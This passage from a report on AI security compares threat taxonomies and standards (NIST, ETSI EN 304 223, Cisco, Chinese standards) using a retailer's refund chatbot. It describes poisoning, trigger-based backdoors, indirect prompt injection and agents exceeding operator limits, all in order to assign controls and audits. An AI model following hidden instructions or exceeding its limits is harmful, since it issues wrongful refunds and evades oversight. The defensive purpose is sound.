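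The paper's coverage of accidents is also limited. The coalition excludes bias, hallucinations and several other subjects from its work, so a refund rule that the chatbot invents is outside its scope. The tables describe impacts but give no likelihoods, and NIST defines risk in terms of both. The retailer could use the tables to check that it has considered a threat, but not to decide which of the 36 to deal with first.

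The coalition criticises existing frameworks, including OWASP's, for focusing on deployed models and neglecting the development pipeline. This is unfair to OWASP, which has a group of development-time threats. The coalition's comparison also omits NIST's attack taxonomy, which covers poisoning in detail.

### Cisco's integrated framework

In Cisco's framework, Chang and colleagues make the broader criticism that the MITRE, NIST and OWASP schemes each cover "only slices" of the field. Their taxonomy has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It also has 25 categories of harmful content, including hallucinations and unauthorised medical advice, which a model can produce without being attacked. Separate lists cover 22 supply chain threats and 14 threats to MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools.

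They support their criticism with a table that rates the schemes on seven aspects, such as supply chain, content safety and the use of several agents. Cisco's framework gets "Yes" for all seven. MITRE ATLAS, NIST's attack taxonomy and OWASP's lists each get only one "Yes", and "Partial" for supply chain.

The claim that each scheme is partial is correct, but the table is weak evidence that Cisco's is complete. Cisco sells security products, and its own staff chose the seven aspects and awarded the ratings. Chang and colleagues explain their ratings in prose but don't define the difference between "Partial" and "Yes". Some ratings are also hard to understand. For example, NIST's attack taxonomy gets only "Partial" for AI security, which is its entire subject. ATLAS's low rating for content safety is less of a criticism, because ATLAS was not designed to cover harmful content.

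A more complete scheme is also harder to keep consistent. Chang and colleagues use OB-002 for data theft in one passage but for jailbreaks in the full list. They use OB-005 for "system manipulation" in the text but for "persistence" in the list. A company that records incidents by these numbers needs to use the full list rather than the examples in the text.

The framework doesn't separate supply-side and runtime threats either. One of the four groups in its supply chain list is "operational and runtime threats", which includes malicious code that runs when someone loads a model. This grouping helps readers trace a compromised component to the damage it does, but it also includes model extraction, which an outsider can carry out by querying an uncompromised model.

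The table compares how three of these schemes classify two attacks and two failures without an attacker.

| Problem | NIST, AI 600-1 | Coalition for Secure AI | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Information security, though one action treats it as a value chain risk | Data | Feedback loop manipulation; also in the supply chain list |
| Hidden instruction in a product review | Information security | Application | Goal hijacking |
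| Software library that nobody maintains | Value chain and component integration | Application | No entry of its own |
| Chatbot invents a refund rule | Confabulation (false content) | Outside its scope | Harmful content |

All three taxonomies cover both kinds of attack, but only NIST's has headings for both neglected software and false answers. Chang and colleagues mention outdated dependencies, but the entries in their supply chain list mostly describe sabotage. The coalition's taxonomy includes neglected software but not false answers. An organisation that wants to manage accidents as well as attacks therefore can't assume that a longer list will cover more accidents.

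### From attacks to a risk register

A company usually records its risks in a risk register, along with each risk's estimated likelihood and impact and the person responsible for it. Recording attacks this way loses technical detail. An engineer who reads an entry for "compromised third-party model" can't tell whether to look for malicious code in a pickle file, an altered copy of the weights or a backdoor learned from poisoned web text. The company can keep some of this detail by listing the relevant attacks under each risk, with their NIST identifiers.

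In return, someone is responsible for each problem. An engineer can verify a model's signature but probably can't negotiate a contract or find a second supplier. NIST's profile links its actions on third parties to procurement as well as to operation and monitoring. If the retailer makes its purchasing manager responsible for dependence on the model's developer, the manager will keep tracking that risk after the engineers have ruled out a backdoor.

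A register also helps managers set priorities. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, recommends using registers of technology risks to build a picture of risk across the organisation. The accompanying bulletin, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), explains that describing these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms lets executives compare them with non-technical ones.

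One simple method is to multiply the likelihood of an event by its cost. Suppose the retailer estimates a 1% chance this year that a backdoor will cost it $800,000, and a 30% chance that its provider will change the model without warning and cause $60,000 of errors:

Backdoor: 0.01 × $800,000 = $8,000

Unannounced change: 0.30 × $60,000 = $18,000

On these invented figures, the retailer should deal with the unannounced change first, although no attack taxonomy would list it. But if the chance of a backdoor were 3%, its expected cost would rise to $24,000 and the backdoor would come first. The retailer has little basis for choosing between 1% and 3%. NIST acknowledges in AI 600-1 that poor visibility of training data makes risks harder to estimate. Attackers also change their methods when defences improve, so past incidents are a poor guide to future ones. Unless a risk register also records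 how uncertain an estimate is, readers may mistake a guess for a measurement.

Companies can also count the same risk twice. The bulletin lists supply chain and "super intelligence" as separate areas of technology risk, and a poisoned model belongs to both. Two departments may each enter it in their own register, which can lead the company to overestimate its total exposure, or each may expect the other to enter it, which leaves no one responsible for the risk.

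Finally, a risk taxonomy can include harm that an AI system causes without an attacker. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defined one such category, the "control incident". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits or oversight. The agencies count actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed, because an adversary directed them. The definition therefore separates both supply-side and runtime attacks from an agent's own departures from its task.

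An unauthorised refund looks the same in the payment record whether a hidden instruction caused it or the agent exceeded its limits on its own. The retailer's risk register therefore needs an entry for unauthorised refunds that staff can act on before they know the cause.

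## Which controls the standards assign, by phase and by party

The retailer can use a risk register to make its own staff responsible for unauthorised refunds, but not to assign work to another company. The model's developer can make such refunds less likely by training the model to resist hidden instructions, and the retailer can do the same by restricting the refund tool. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the text of EN 304 223, has 72 provisions, and nearly all of them name the party that has to act.

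### From British guidance to a European Standard

The standard grew out of the *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in November 2023. The guidelines cover four phases: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They describe what a careful provider of an AI system does. For example, it treats a downloaded model as untrusted code, so it scans and isolates the file. It also computes hashes of its own models as soon as it has trained them, and gives customers good audit logs at no extra charge.

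The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote a voluntary code of practice and consulted on it in 2024. Many respondents wanted guidance on how to follow it. According to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, the department commissioned an implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect who co-leads OWASP's list of the top ten risks for language-model applications. DSIT planned to submit both documents to ETSI as the basis for an international standard and guide.

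ETSI published the requirements as TS 104 223 in April 2025 and the guide as TR 104 128 a month later. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) often refers readers to OWASP's lists. A leader of one of those lists wrote the original guide, so the references are not an independent endorsement.

ETSI adopted the European Standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The British government planned to revise its code to match, according to Wired-Gov, a news service for the UK public sector.

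The ETSI standard still shows its British origin in its definition of end-users, which refers to expectations in "the voluntary Code" without identifying that code. The main structural change since 2023 is a fifth phase, end of life, which covers the disposal of data and models.

### Requirements and recommendations

In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one requirement and 23 contain only recommendations. The table shows how they divide among the 13 principles.

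| Phase | Principle | Provisions | Only recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks | 5 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | 9 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 7 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 5 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 7 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 6 | 1 |
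| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 6 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 6 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 5 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations | 4 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 4 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 |

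All six supply chain provisions contain requirements, while seven of the ten testing and monitoring provisions are only recommendations. An organisation could therefore meet every requirement and still do little to look for attacks on its running system.

The phases describe when an organisation does the work, which may be long before the attack. For instance, restricting a chatbot's permissions belongs to the design phase, although the restriction protects the chatbot at runtime. The only principle under deployment is about communicating with the people who use the system or are affected by it.

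### The parties

ETSI defines five groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and System Operators deploy or maintain one. Data Custodians control access to the data a system needs and protect that data's integrity. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. Affected Entities are people and technologies that don't necessarily interact with the system.

The definition of the fifth group, Affected Entities, probably contains a mistake. It covers those "not directly affected" by AI systems, but another provision recommends helping Affected Entities after a security incident, which would make little sense if the incident could not affect them.

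One organisation can belong to several groups. The retailer is a System Operator because it runs the chatbot, and a Data Custodian because it controls the order database. It is probably also a Developer, because it adapted the system by writing the system prompt and connecting the refund tool. Its supplier, which trained the underlying model, is a Developer too. A provision addressed to "Developers" may therefore apply to the retailer, the supplier or both. For example, only the supplier can document the pre-training data, but the retailer has to document any data it adds in fine-tuning.

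ETSI says that Developers can be "providers" under the EU AI Act and System Operators can be "deployers". A System Operator that changes a system can also become a provider, so the retailer may take on some of a provider's legal duties even if it bought the model.

### Securing the supply chain

Principle 7 starts with a general requirement to follow secure supply chain processes. ETSI's guide illustrates the provisions with four kinds of organisation: one that builds a chatbot on another company's API, one that trains an open model further to detect fraud, one that provides a large language model, and a small one that works with open models. The retailer resembles the first two.

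For the chatbot, the guide suggests fixing critical vulnerabilities in third-party software within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and low-risk ones within 30 days. These deadlines suit a library whose maintainer has released a patch, but they are harder to apply to a backdoor in a hosted model, which the retailer can't repair.

The standard also allows organisations to use components that are poorly documented or secured. A System Operator that does so has to justify the choice in writing, for instance by explaining that no other supplier exists. It also has to assess the risk, apply mitigating controls and share the documentation with End-users.

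The guide gives the example of a company that finds a fraud detection model on a public hub. The model raises fewer false alarms than its rivals, but it has no documentation and its developer can't supply any. The company records how the model compares with the alternatives, scans it for malicious code and tests its resistance to adversarial inputs. It first uses the model on low-risk cases with extra monitoring, and it hires former members of the team that built the model to help with testing. It also tells the customers in the trial why it chose the model.

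These steps would probably reveal ordinary defects, but they could miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Starting with low-risk cases limits the damage only if the trigger appears during the trial. A written justification helps managers and auditors understand the decision, but it does not make the component safer.

Another provision requires Developers and System Operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. The guide is more lenient because, for a chatbot, it suggests either consulting external evaluations or running independent tests. A retailer that only consults external evaluations would follow the guide but could fall short of the standard, because it has not re-run them.

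The last provision requires System Operators to tell End-users before they update a model. The guide recommends at least a month's notice and a chance to test the new version. However, ETSI doesn't clearly require the model's Developer to give the System Operator advance notice. It requires Developers to notify System Operators of security updates, but only recommends helping them evaluate other changes, for example through preview access or APIs with fixed versions. The retailer could therefore learn of a change too late to give its customers the required notice. A contract that guarantees the retailer advance notice would prevent this.

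Two requirements about suppliers appear under principle 2 instead. An organisation has to assess the AI-specific risks of any external component it uses and carry out due diligence on any external provider it works with. ETSI recommends making sure that the provider follows the standard too. The guide suggests asking the provider for evidence or, if a small organisation can't get any, reading the provider's documentation and recording the findings.

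### Documenting data, models and prompts

Developers have to record where they obtained public training data and how they used it. ETSI explains that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". If researchers report that a website was poisoned during a particular week, these records can show whether a developer downloaded pages from it that week.

ETSI only recommends the most useful details: the records "should" include at least the source, such as a page's web address, and the date and time of collection. A developer could arguably meet the requirement with a general description of its datasets, which would help little in tracing one bad page.

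Developers also have to publish hashes for model components they share with others. ETSI's guide marks this provision as not applicable to the chatbot, whose maker receives answers through an API but doesn't receive any model files. The fraud detection company has to give its clients hashes of the models it shares with them.

The guide also recommends that Developers log changes to system prompts and other settings, and that administrators receive an alert when someone modifies a prompt that contains safeguards. If an employee removed the line in the retailer's system prompt that forbids refunds to new bank accounts, the alert could reach the security team before an attacker noticed the change.

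The guide also recommends logging the address and collection time of all data in a RAG system, along with the search terms and the documents found. These records would help investigators after an indirect prompt injection. The standard's provisions on recording sources cover only training data, so the guide is more useful here.

### Testing before release

ETSI requires Developers to include security testing in their assessment of everything they release, and System Operators to test a system before they deploy it, with the Developers' support. It recommends using independent testers with relevant skills.

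The two sets of tests find different problems, because a model's developer can't know that the retailer will let its chatbot read customers' PDF files and send email. In ETSI's guide, the chatbot's maker identifies hidden instructions in uploaded PDFs as a threat and adds them to its annual penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the system. However, models, tools and attackers can all change between annual tests. The test should let the specialists revise failed attacks, as an adaptive attacker would.

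ETSI recommends that Developers share their findings with System Operators. In the guide's example, a fraud detector is worse at rejecting evasion attacks when a payment goes to a seller the customer has used before. A bank that knows this could add a separate check for such payments. Otherwise, it might treat familiar sellers as especially safe and make the weakness worse.

The guide also recommends checking that a model's outputs don't let people reverse engineer it or its training data. For example, it suggests that a fraud detector report broad risk levels instead of the reasons for its scores. This makes the model harder to copy but gives honest staff less information when they review a rejected order.

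### Updates and monitoring

Developers must provide security updates where possible, and System Operators must pass them on to End-users. Developers also need contingency plans for systems they can't update. ETSI's guide describes a chatbot that has to stay on an old version because it is connected to outdated customer-records software. Its maker limits the rate of requests and keeps more detailed logs, so attacks are slower and easier to notice, but the flaw remains.

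ETSI recommends that Developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. In the guide's example, a retailer that switches its chatbot to a new major version of the underlying model runs automated tests to confirm that its safeguards still work. These tests matter even if the new model is generally more secure, because the retailer may have tuned its prompts and filters to the old one.

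The only monitoring ETSI requires of System Operators is logging system and user actions. It only recommends analysing the logs, watching for changes in performance and monitoring a model's internal state. The retailer could therefore meet the requirement without anyone regularly reading its logs. Investigators could still use the logs after an attack, but the logs wouldn't alert anyone during it.

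The guide recommends recording details such as the time and session of each exchange with the chatbot, and omitting full prompts and answers unless they are anonymised or needed for troubleshooting. This protects customers' privacy, but the time of a message does not show whether it contained an attack. The guide also recommends recording the identifiers of retrieved documents, which partly makes up for this.

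The guide suggests that the chatbot's maker do nothing about the model's internal state, because another company, the model's provider, operates the model. Only the provider can watch for signs of a backdoor or an attack inside the model, and this monitoring is recommended but not required.

### How the standard covers runtime attacks

ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection in the standard's introduction, but none of the 72 provisions names it. No principle is devoted to runtime attacks either. The controls against them are spread over several principles:

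- Principle 2 requires Developers and System Operators to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks, and to give a system only the permissions it needs.
- Principle 3 requires them to analyse threats and manage the risks. Developers also have to manage the risk from features the system doesn't use.
- Principle 4 covers human oversight. Where an organisation relies on oversight to control a risk, it has to build and maintain technical measures that support it.
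- Principle 5 requires checks on data and inputs.
- Principle 6 requires Developers who offer an API to protect it against attacks, for example by limiting how often customers can query the model.
- Principles 9 and 12 cover testing and monitoring.

The requirement to withstand adversarial attacks is the broadest. No current language model can meet it if it is read literally, since determined attackers have found ways past every model and most defences that researchers have tested. ETSI recognises elsewhere that AI systems remain at higher risk even with controls in place. The sensible reading is therefore that organisations must design for resistance and recovery but need not guarantee that every attack will fail. The guide supports this reading by recommending that organisations model the threats, document a control for each and link every control to a test.

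The requirement to check inputs applies "when designing the model" and again when someone revises the model because of user feedback or continuous learning. This wording fits the poisoning of a system such as Tay, but it doesn't clearly require the retailer to check each product review that its chatbot retrieves.

The permissions requirement is more useful against prompt injection because it limits the damage after the model has followed a malicious instruction. ETSI's guide notes that an attacker can coerce an agent and that the agent's actions are not fully predictable. It recommends examining what would happen if the agent used its connections in the wrong order or for the wrong purpose. A security specialist can also review the full list of connections and permissions to work out what harm someone could do with them. For the retailer, the specialist might notice that a chatbot that can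 change a customer's bank details and then issue a refund is more dangerous than one that can do only one of these.

The standard also requires the Developer to manage the risk from unused features. If the retailer's chatbot handles only text but runs on a model that also accepts images, an attacker might send instructions inside a picture. Blocking image uploads is the simplest way to manage that risk.

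A company that reads only the supply chain principle will therefore miss most of its duties on runtime attacks, and no other principle contains them all. The retailer's security team could make its own list of these provisions, which address indirect prompt injection among other threats.

### The American documents

NIST divides similar work among several publications. SP 800-218A, from July 2024, extends NIST's general guide on secure software development to cover generative AI. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, SP 800-218A identifies the parts of a model that are critical for security and good practices for protecting them. One practice is to check training data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it. SP 800-218A does not cover the deployment and operation of AI systems, so it is mainly a supply-side document.

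The second publication, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI to help organisations plan their security as a whole. The framework describes the results a security programme should achieve, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them, and leaves the choice of controls to the organisation. The profile's "Secure" section covers organisations that add AI to their own operations. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, one of its examples is a customer-service organisation, so this section would apply to the retailer.

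Seven of the draft's nine authors work for MITRE, which develops ATLAS, so agreement between the draft and ATLAS would again be weak independent evidence. NIST released this preliminary draft in December 2025 and planned to follow it with an initial public draft in 2026.

The overlays for SP 800-53 are meant to turn such goals into specific controls. NIST plans to publish the five overlays in four volumes, with the overlays for single agents and groups of agents sharing a volume. A fifth publication would explain the method.

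NIST has repeatedly missed its own dates for publishing overlay drafts. It first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In a January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) moved the first two drafts to the third quarter, which ended in June, and planned to finish the series in 2027. As of 2 December 2026, NIST's project page listed no public draft of any overlay.

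### How an overlay changes a control

The January outline shows how the overlays would work. One of its examples is AC-06, the general catalogue's control on least privilege. The overlay leaves the requirement unchanged and explains how to apply it to a predictive AI system.

NIST specifies that the control applies continuously, from training to maintenance. It covers people, software services, AI agents and the automated processes that train a model. NIST suggests giving each process its own identity and limiting each service account to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. It also links the control to two entries in the attack taxonomy, NISTAML.011 for model poisoning and NISTAML.013 for data poisoning.

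The retailer could apply this to its fraud detector. The training process would be allowed to read past orders and save a new model for approval, but not to replace the model in use. The live detector would be allowed to read the approved model and incoming orders, but not to change the training data. An intruder who took over the live detector then could not use its account to poison the next version. The general control already implies these limits, but a security team used to managing people's accounts might not think to apply them to a training process.

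An overlay can also specify what the catalogue leaves each organisation to decide. For example, RA-05, the control on vulnerability scanning, lets an organisation choose how often to scan. NIST proposes scanning when the system goes into service, after significant changes to the model or the processes that feed it, and at intervals that depend on the risk.

Finally, an overlay can add controls. NIST assumes that an organisation already uses the "moderate" baseline, its standard selection of controls for systems whose failure would cause serious but not catastrophic harm. Five of the 11 controls worked out in the outline belong to that baseline. The other six would be additions, including measures to prevent attackers from extracting information about the model. A small retailer without the baseline would have much more to do than the overlay lists.

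Some links between controls and attacks in NIST's outline need correction. The outline links monitoring for denial-of-service attacks to model extraction (.031), although NIST's taxonomy has a separate entry for attacks that exhaust computing resources (.014). It doesn't link least privilege to model poisoning that damages integrity (.026). These problems are less serious than they would be in a finished standard, because the outline is incomplete and meant for discussion. But software that selected controls by attack number would repeat them.

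NIST recommends checking inputs for system commands in much the same way as for SQL injection. That may work for a predictive system that expects orders or sensor readings in a fixed format, but the comparison shouldn't be copied into the overlay for generative AI. The NCSC's David C has explained why it gives false reassurance about language models.

ETSI names the responsible parties in each provision, while NIST addresses each overlay to "the organization" and plans a separate volume for AI developers. Under NIST's plan, a company would find all its controls in the volumes that apply to it, but it would have to compare two volumes to see how its work fits with its supplier's.

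### China's standards for data, annotation and services

China divides its standards by activity. It published three national standards on generative AI in April 2025, which took effect on 1 November. GB/T 45652 covers data for pre-training and fine-tuning, GB/T 45674 covers annotation (the labelling and rating of data by people), and GB/T 45654 sets basic security requirements for services. The "T" means they are recommended, but regulations from 2023 already make providers of public generative AI services responsible for their training data and for the content they generate.

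A separate standard for annotation is useful because hired annotators can poison a model. TC260's 2024 technical document on generative AI services, a forerunner of the service standard, barred one person from both labelling and reviewing data in the same task, so a dishonest annotator could not approve their own labels.

"Security" in these documents also includes preventing unlawful or harmful content. The 2024 document told providers to reject a data source if such material made up more than 5% of it. That limit may keep out a website full of such material, but it offers little protection against a planted backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors that produce gibberish using a far smaller share of poisoned text, and a poisoned document need not contain anything unlawful.

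The Chinese approach puts most of the responsibility on the service provider. This gives the public one company to hold accountable, but a provider that builds on someone else's model can't inspect all of that model's training data.

### Where responsibility falls between supplier and deployer

CISA and NCSC argued in 2023 that the provider of an AI component should take responsibility for the security of customers further down the supply chain. They reasoned that customers usually lack the information or expertise to judge the risks themselves. If a provider can't remove a risk, it should tell its customers and advise them on using the component safely.

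ETSI made the duty to inform a requirement. Developers have to tell System Operators about threats they can't resolve, and System Operators have to tell End-users. But the standard also gives System Operators many other duties. If a supplier discloses that its model remains open to prompt injection, the retailer has to decide which controls to add, considering their cost and how much risk it accepts.

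The table gives the main assignments in EN 304 223. All are requirements unless marked as recommended.

| Phase | Threat | Control | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Poisoned or malicious external component | Assess AI-specific risks and carry out due diligence | The Developer or System Operator that uses it |
| Design | Hidden instruction that makes an agent misuse a tool | Grant only the permissions the system needs | Developer and System Operator |
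| Development | Poisoned public training data | Record where the data came from and how it was used | Developer |
| Development | Altered model file | Publish hashes | Developer |
| Development | Model extraction or other attack through an API | Limit the rate of queries or use similar controls | Developer that offers the API |
| Development | Weakness that an attacker could exploit after launch | Test before release, and again before deployment | Developer before release; System Operator before deployment |
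| Deployment | Unsafe use by people who don't know the system's limits | Explain proper use, limitations and likely failures | System Operator, with information from the Developer |
| Maintenance | Flaw discovered after release | Provide a security update and pass it on | Developer provides it; System Operator passes it on |
| Maintenance | Attack on the running system | Log actions; analyse the logs (recommended) | System Operator |
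| End of life | Sensitive data left in a retired system | Delete data and settings securely | Developer or System Operator, with the Data Custodian |

Responsibility is clearest where only one party can act. The model's supplier has to document the pre-training data because the retailer has never seen it, and the retailer has to keep the chatbot's logs because the supplier doesn't run the refund tool.

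Responsibility is less clear where ETSI names both the supplier and the retailer. Both have to make the system withstand adversarial attacks, but the standard doesn't specify how much resistance the model needs before the retailer adds its own defences. After a successful prompt injection, each could blame the other. In practice, the retailer should be responsible for what the chatbot is allowed to do, and the supplier for how the model was trained and tested.

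Open models can shift more of the work to the retailer. ETSI acknowledges that some provisions for Developers are less applicable to open-source models. If a volunteer publishes a model and then abandons it, nobody may be left to update it. A retailer that adapts the model becomes a Developer and has to plan for flaws it may not have the skills to fix.

The standard is also voluntary, so the retailer needs a contract to bind its supplier to it. ETSI's guide describes a chatbot maker that asks its model provider for commitments on encryption and data retention, and for a ban on retraining with customers' data. When the provider refuses, the chatbot maker moves to a competitor that accepts. A small retailer may find that every suitable provider offers the same fixed terms, but it can still reduce its exposure without a supplier's consent by removing the chatbot's access to refunds.

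## How developers and auditors apply the guidance

Suppose the retailer stops renting its chatbot's model and downloads an open-weight one. It fine-tunes the model on 40,000 old support tickets, connects it to a store of policy documents and lets it issue refunds. The retailer is now clearly a Developer under EN 304 223, as well as a System Operator and Data Custodian, so most of the evidence an auditor needs must come from the retailer's own records.

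### An inventory of the support assistant

ETSI requires an inventory of assets that includes the connections between them. For this assistant, it would contain at least:

- the downloaded weights, with their publisher, version, hash and signature
- the support tickets and the software that cleaned them
- the training code and every library it uses
- the fine-tuned weights, including copies saved during training
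- the system prompt and the filters on inputs and outputs
- the document store and the software that searches it
- the refund tool, its account and its spending limits
- the logs and the test cases

The retailer should also record who can change each item, because a list of software alone would not show, for example, that a temporary contractor can edit the tickets.

Some inventory entries need breaking down further. The Coalition for Secure AI divides a retrieval system into four parts: a model that turns text into embeddings, a database that stores them, search software, and software that arranges the results for the language model. An engineer who writes only "document store" could forget that the embedding model is also a download. If someone has tampered with that model, certain questions may retrieve the wrong documents even though every document is genuine. Filters also belong in the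 inventory, since an attacker who controls one could let chosen messages through while the filter appears to work normally.

For training data, the coalition recommends a manifest that lists each source with its exact version, origin, checksum, size and any processing. It also recommends protecting the record of how developers mix their sources. Suppose the retailer trains on 90% tickets and 10% questions about current policy. Someone who reversed those proportions could change how the assistant behaves without altering any documents, so every document's checksum would still match.

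An inventory can also miss tools that nobody approved. The UK's NCSC warned in September 2026 about "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use outside their organisation's approved systems, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. If support staff paste tickets into a public chatbot, the retailer won't find the chatbot by listing what its engineers built. An auditor could compare the inventory with expense claims and network records.

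### Six threats to the assistant

The table gives three supply-side threats followed by three runtime threats, with one control for each. In practice, the retailer would use several.

| Threat | Control | Owner | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copy of the base model | Check the publisher's signature before loading the weights | Lead model engineer | Record of the check; hash of the weights in use | A backdoor in the publisher's original |
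| Poisoned support tickets | Compare each staff reply with the copy originally sent to the customer | Head of customer support | Results of the comparison; history of edits | Bad replies that staff really sent |
| Malicious software package | Install only approved versions with matching hashes | Head of software engineering | Approved list; list of what is installed | A package that was malicious when approved |
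| Hidden instruction in a stored document causes refunds | Payment software limits the amount and pays only to the original card | Payments manager | Settings; attempts to exceed the limits | Wrongful refunds within the limits |
| Customer talks the assistant into a large refund | A person approves refunds above $100 | Returns manager | Approval records, including the time spent on each | Smaller refunds; careless approvals |
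| Customer obtains someone else's data | Search software returns only records that the logged-in customer may see | Head of data protection | Access rules; tests with two customer accounts | Details the model memorised from tickets |

ETSI assigns duties to kinds of organisation, so the retailer has to decide which of its staff will carry them out. The payments manager is better suited to be responsible for the refund limits than the model engineer, who might want to relax them to make the assistant more helpful.

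The risk from the tickets depends on who could write each part of them. The retailer trains the model to produce replies like those of its staff. A hostile customer can write the question in a training example but usually not the reply, which makes it harder to teach the model a particular response. An employee who can edit old tickets controls both parts, and could pair a trigger phrase with a reply that grants a refund. Comparing the replies in all 40,000 tickets with the email archive would detect such edits, but not a dishonest reply that the employee sent at the time.

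Refund limits don't make the model any harder to manipulate, but they let the retailer estimate the worst case. If payment software caps the assistant's total refunds at $2,000 a day, and staff check refunds every three days, an undetected attack can cost up to:

$2,000 × 3 = $6,000

The calculation holds whether the cause is a hidden instruction, a backdoor or a persuasive customer. It fails if the assistant can change the cap, or if another route to the payment system has no cap. It also leaves out other losses, such as those from a data leak.

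The retailer also needs a way to recover. ETSI requires Developers and System Operators to create, test and maintain a plan for AI incidents, and recommends that System Operators be able to restore a known good state. For this assistant, that means keeping earlier versions of the fine-tuned weights, the system prompt and the document store. An auditor can ask when staff last practised restoring them. The rehearsal should include deleting any memories or documents that an attacker added.

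### What an auditor can check

An auditor verifying the $100 approval rule could start with the retailer's written policy, which shows what managers intended and who is responsible. But the payment software may have a different threshold. Its configuration would show the actual threshold and whether the assistant's account has permission to change it.

Even a correct approval setting may not cover every way to issue a refund. The payment software might have a separate function for bulk refunds, built before the assistant existed, that doesn't require approval. Test results could reveal this if the testers tried that function. The auditor therefore needs the list of attempts as well as the verdict, and needs to know whether the testers used the same model, prompt and tools as the live system.

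Finally, the auditor can watch the live system. They might place a test order for $150, ask the assistant for a refund and see whether the request reaches a human reviewer. This catches differences between the test environment and the real one, but a few transactions can't reveal rare behaviour, so it helps to check old records too. If they show that one employee approved 200 refunds in an hour, the employee can hardly have examined each request.

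A screenshot of the settings is reliable only if whoever took it was honest and careful, so the auditor learns more by watching an engineer export the settings, or by choosing a refund at random and asking for all its log entries. To check the weights, the auditor can hash the file on the live server, because a hash in a spreadsheet may describe a file that the retailer replaced months ago.

Auditors often work from samples, and samples are poor at finding rare sabotage. Suppose 250 of the 40,000 tickets contain poisoned replies and the auditor reads 60 tickets at random. The chance of reading at least one poisoned ticket is:

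1 − (1 − 250/40,000)^60 ≈ 0.31

An auditor would need to read about 480 tickets for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would still have to recognise it. Software that compares every reply with the archived original is more useful, and the auditor can test it by planting a few altered replies in a copy of the data.

Monitoring software can extend live checks over a longer period. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests recording which functions the machine-learning software calls during training and validation, then looking for unusual calls later. In its example, an attempt to extract private data causes unexpected access to files or the network. Such monitoring could detect malicious code in a package, but it is less likely to detect a hidden instruction that makes the assistant call the refund tool, because the assistant normally calls that tool.

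### Records and repeated tests

A signature check on the base model is a typical supply-side control. The auditor can see who published the weights, confirm that the signature is valid and compare the hash with the file in use. Repeating the check will give the same result as long as the file hasn't changed. The check covers only the file's origin, not its behaviour, but the result doesn't depend on an attacker's skill.

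A test for prompt injection gives a different kind of answer. Suppose testers send 300 malicious documents to the assistant and none succeeds. If those 300 were a random sample of the attacks the assistant will face, an auditor could calculate a 95% upper limit on the success rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The true rate would then probably be below 1%. But attackers look for documents that work instead of choosing them at random, and the formula doesn't cover kinds of attack the testers never tried. Kurakin and colleagues' experiments showed that the result also depends heavily on the attacker's ability.

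A useful test report therefore describes the attacker as well as the result. It should state how many attempts the testers made, whether they could revise failed ones, what they knew about the defences and which version of the system they attacked. The retailer should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, system prompt, filters or tools, and from time to time even when nothing has changed, because attackers improve.

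Supply-side records also need revisiting, in their case because problems can be discovered after approval. If the retailer approves a package in March and researchers report in June that it steals passwords, the March record is still accurate but the decision based on it is now wrong. Someone has to compare the list of installed packages with new reports. That is harder for models, which have no comprehensive database of known flaws.

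Some runtime controls are also easy to check from records. The cap on refunds is a setting in ordinary software, and an auditor can read the code that enforces it. Whether the assistant will follow a hidden instruction is harder to check, because it depends on how the model responds to text that nobody has written yet. An auditor should therefore give more weight to a control that works even if the model misbehaves, whether the threat comes from the supply side or arises at runtime.

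### ETSI's work on conformance

EN 304 223 contains requirements but doesn't explain how to test whether a company's AI systems meet them. ETSI assigned that guidance to another document, TS 104 216, which Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 was still in development. EN 304 223 lists TS 104 216 only as an informative reference, so a company can conform to the standard without following it.

Guidance of this kind is needed because some provisions leave a lot to the auditor's judgment. For example, the retailer has to design its assistant to "withstand" adversarial attacks. One auditor might accept a design document and a basic penetration test, while another might insist on weeks of adaptive attacks, and both could say they had assessed the same requirement. Until auditors share a method, a customer who receives an assessment against EN 304 223 should ask what the auditor did for each provision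 and which recommendations the retailer decided not to follow.

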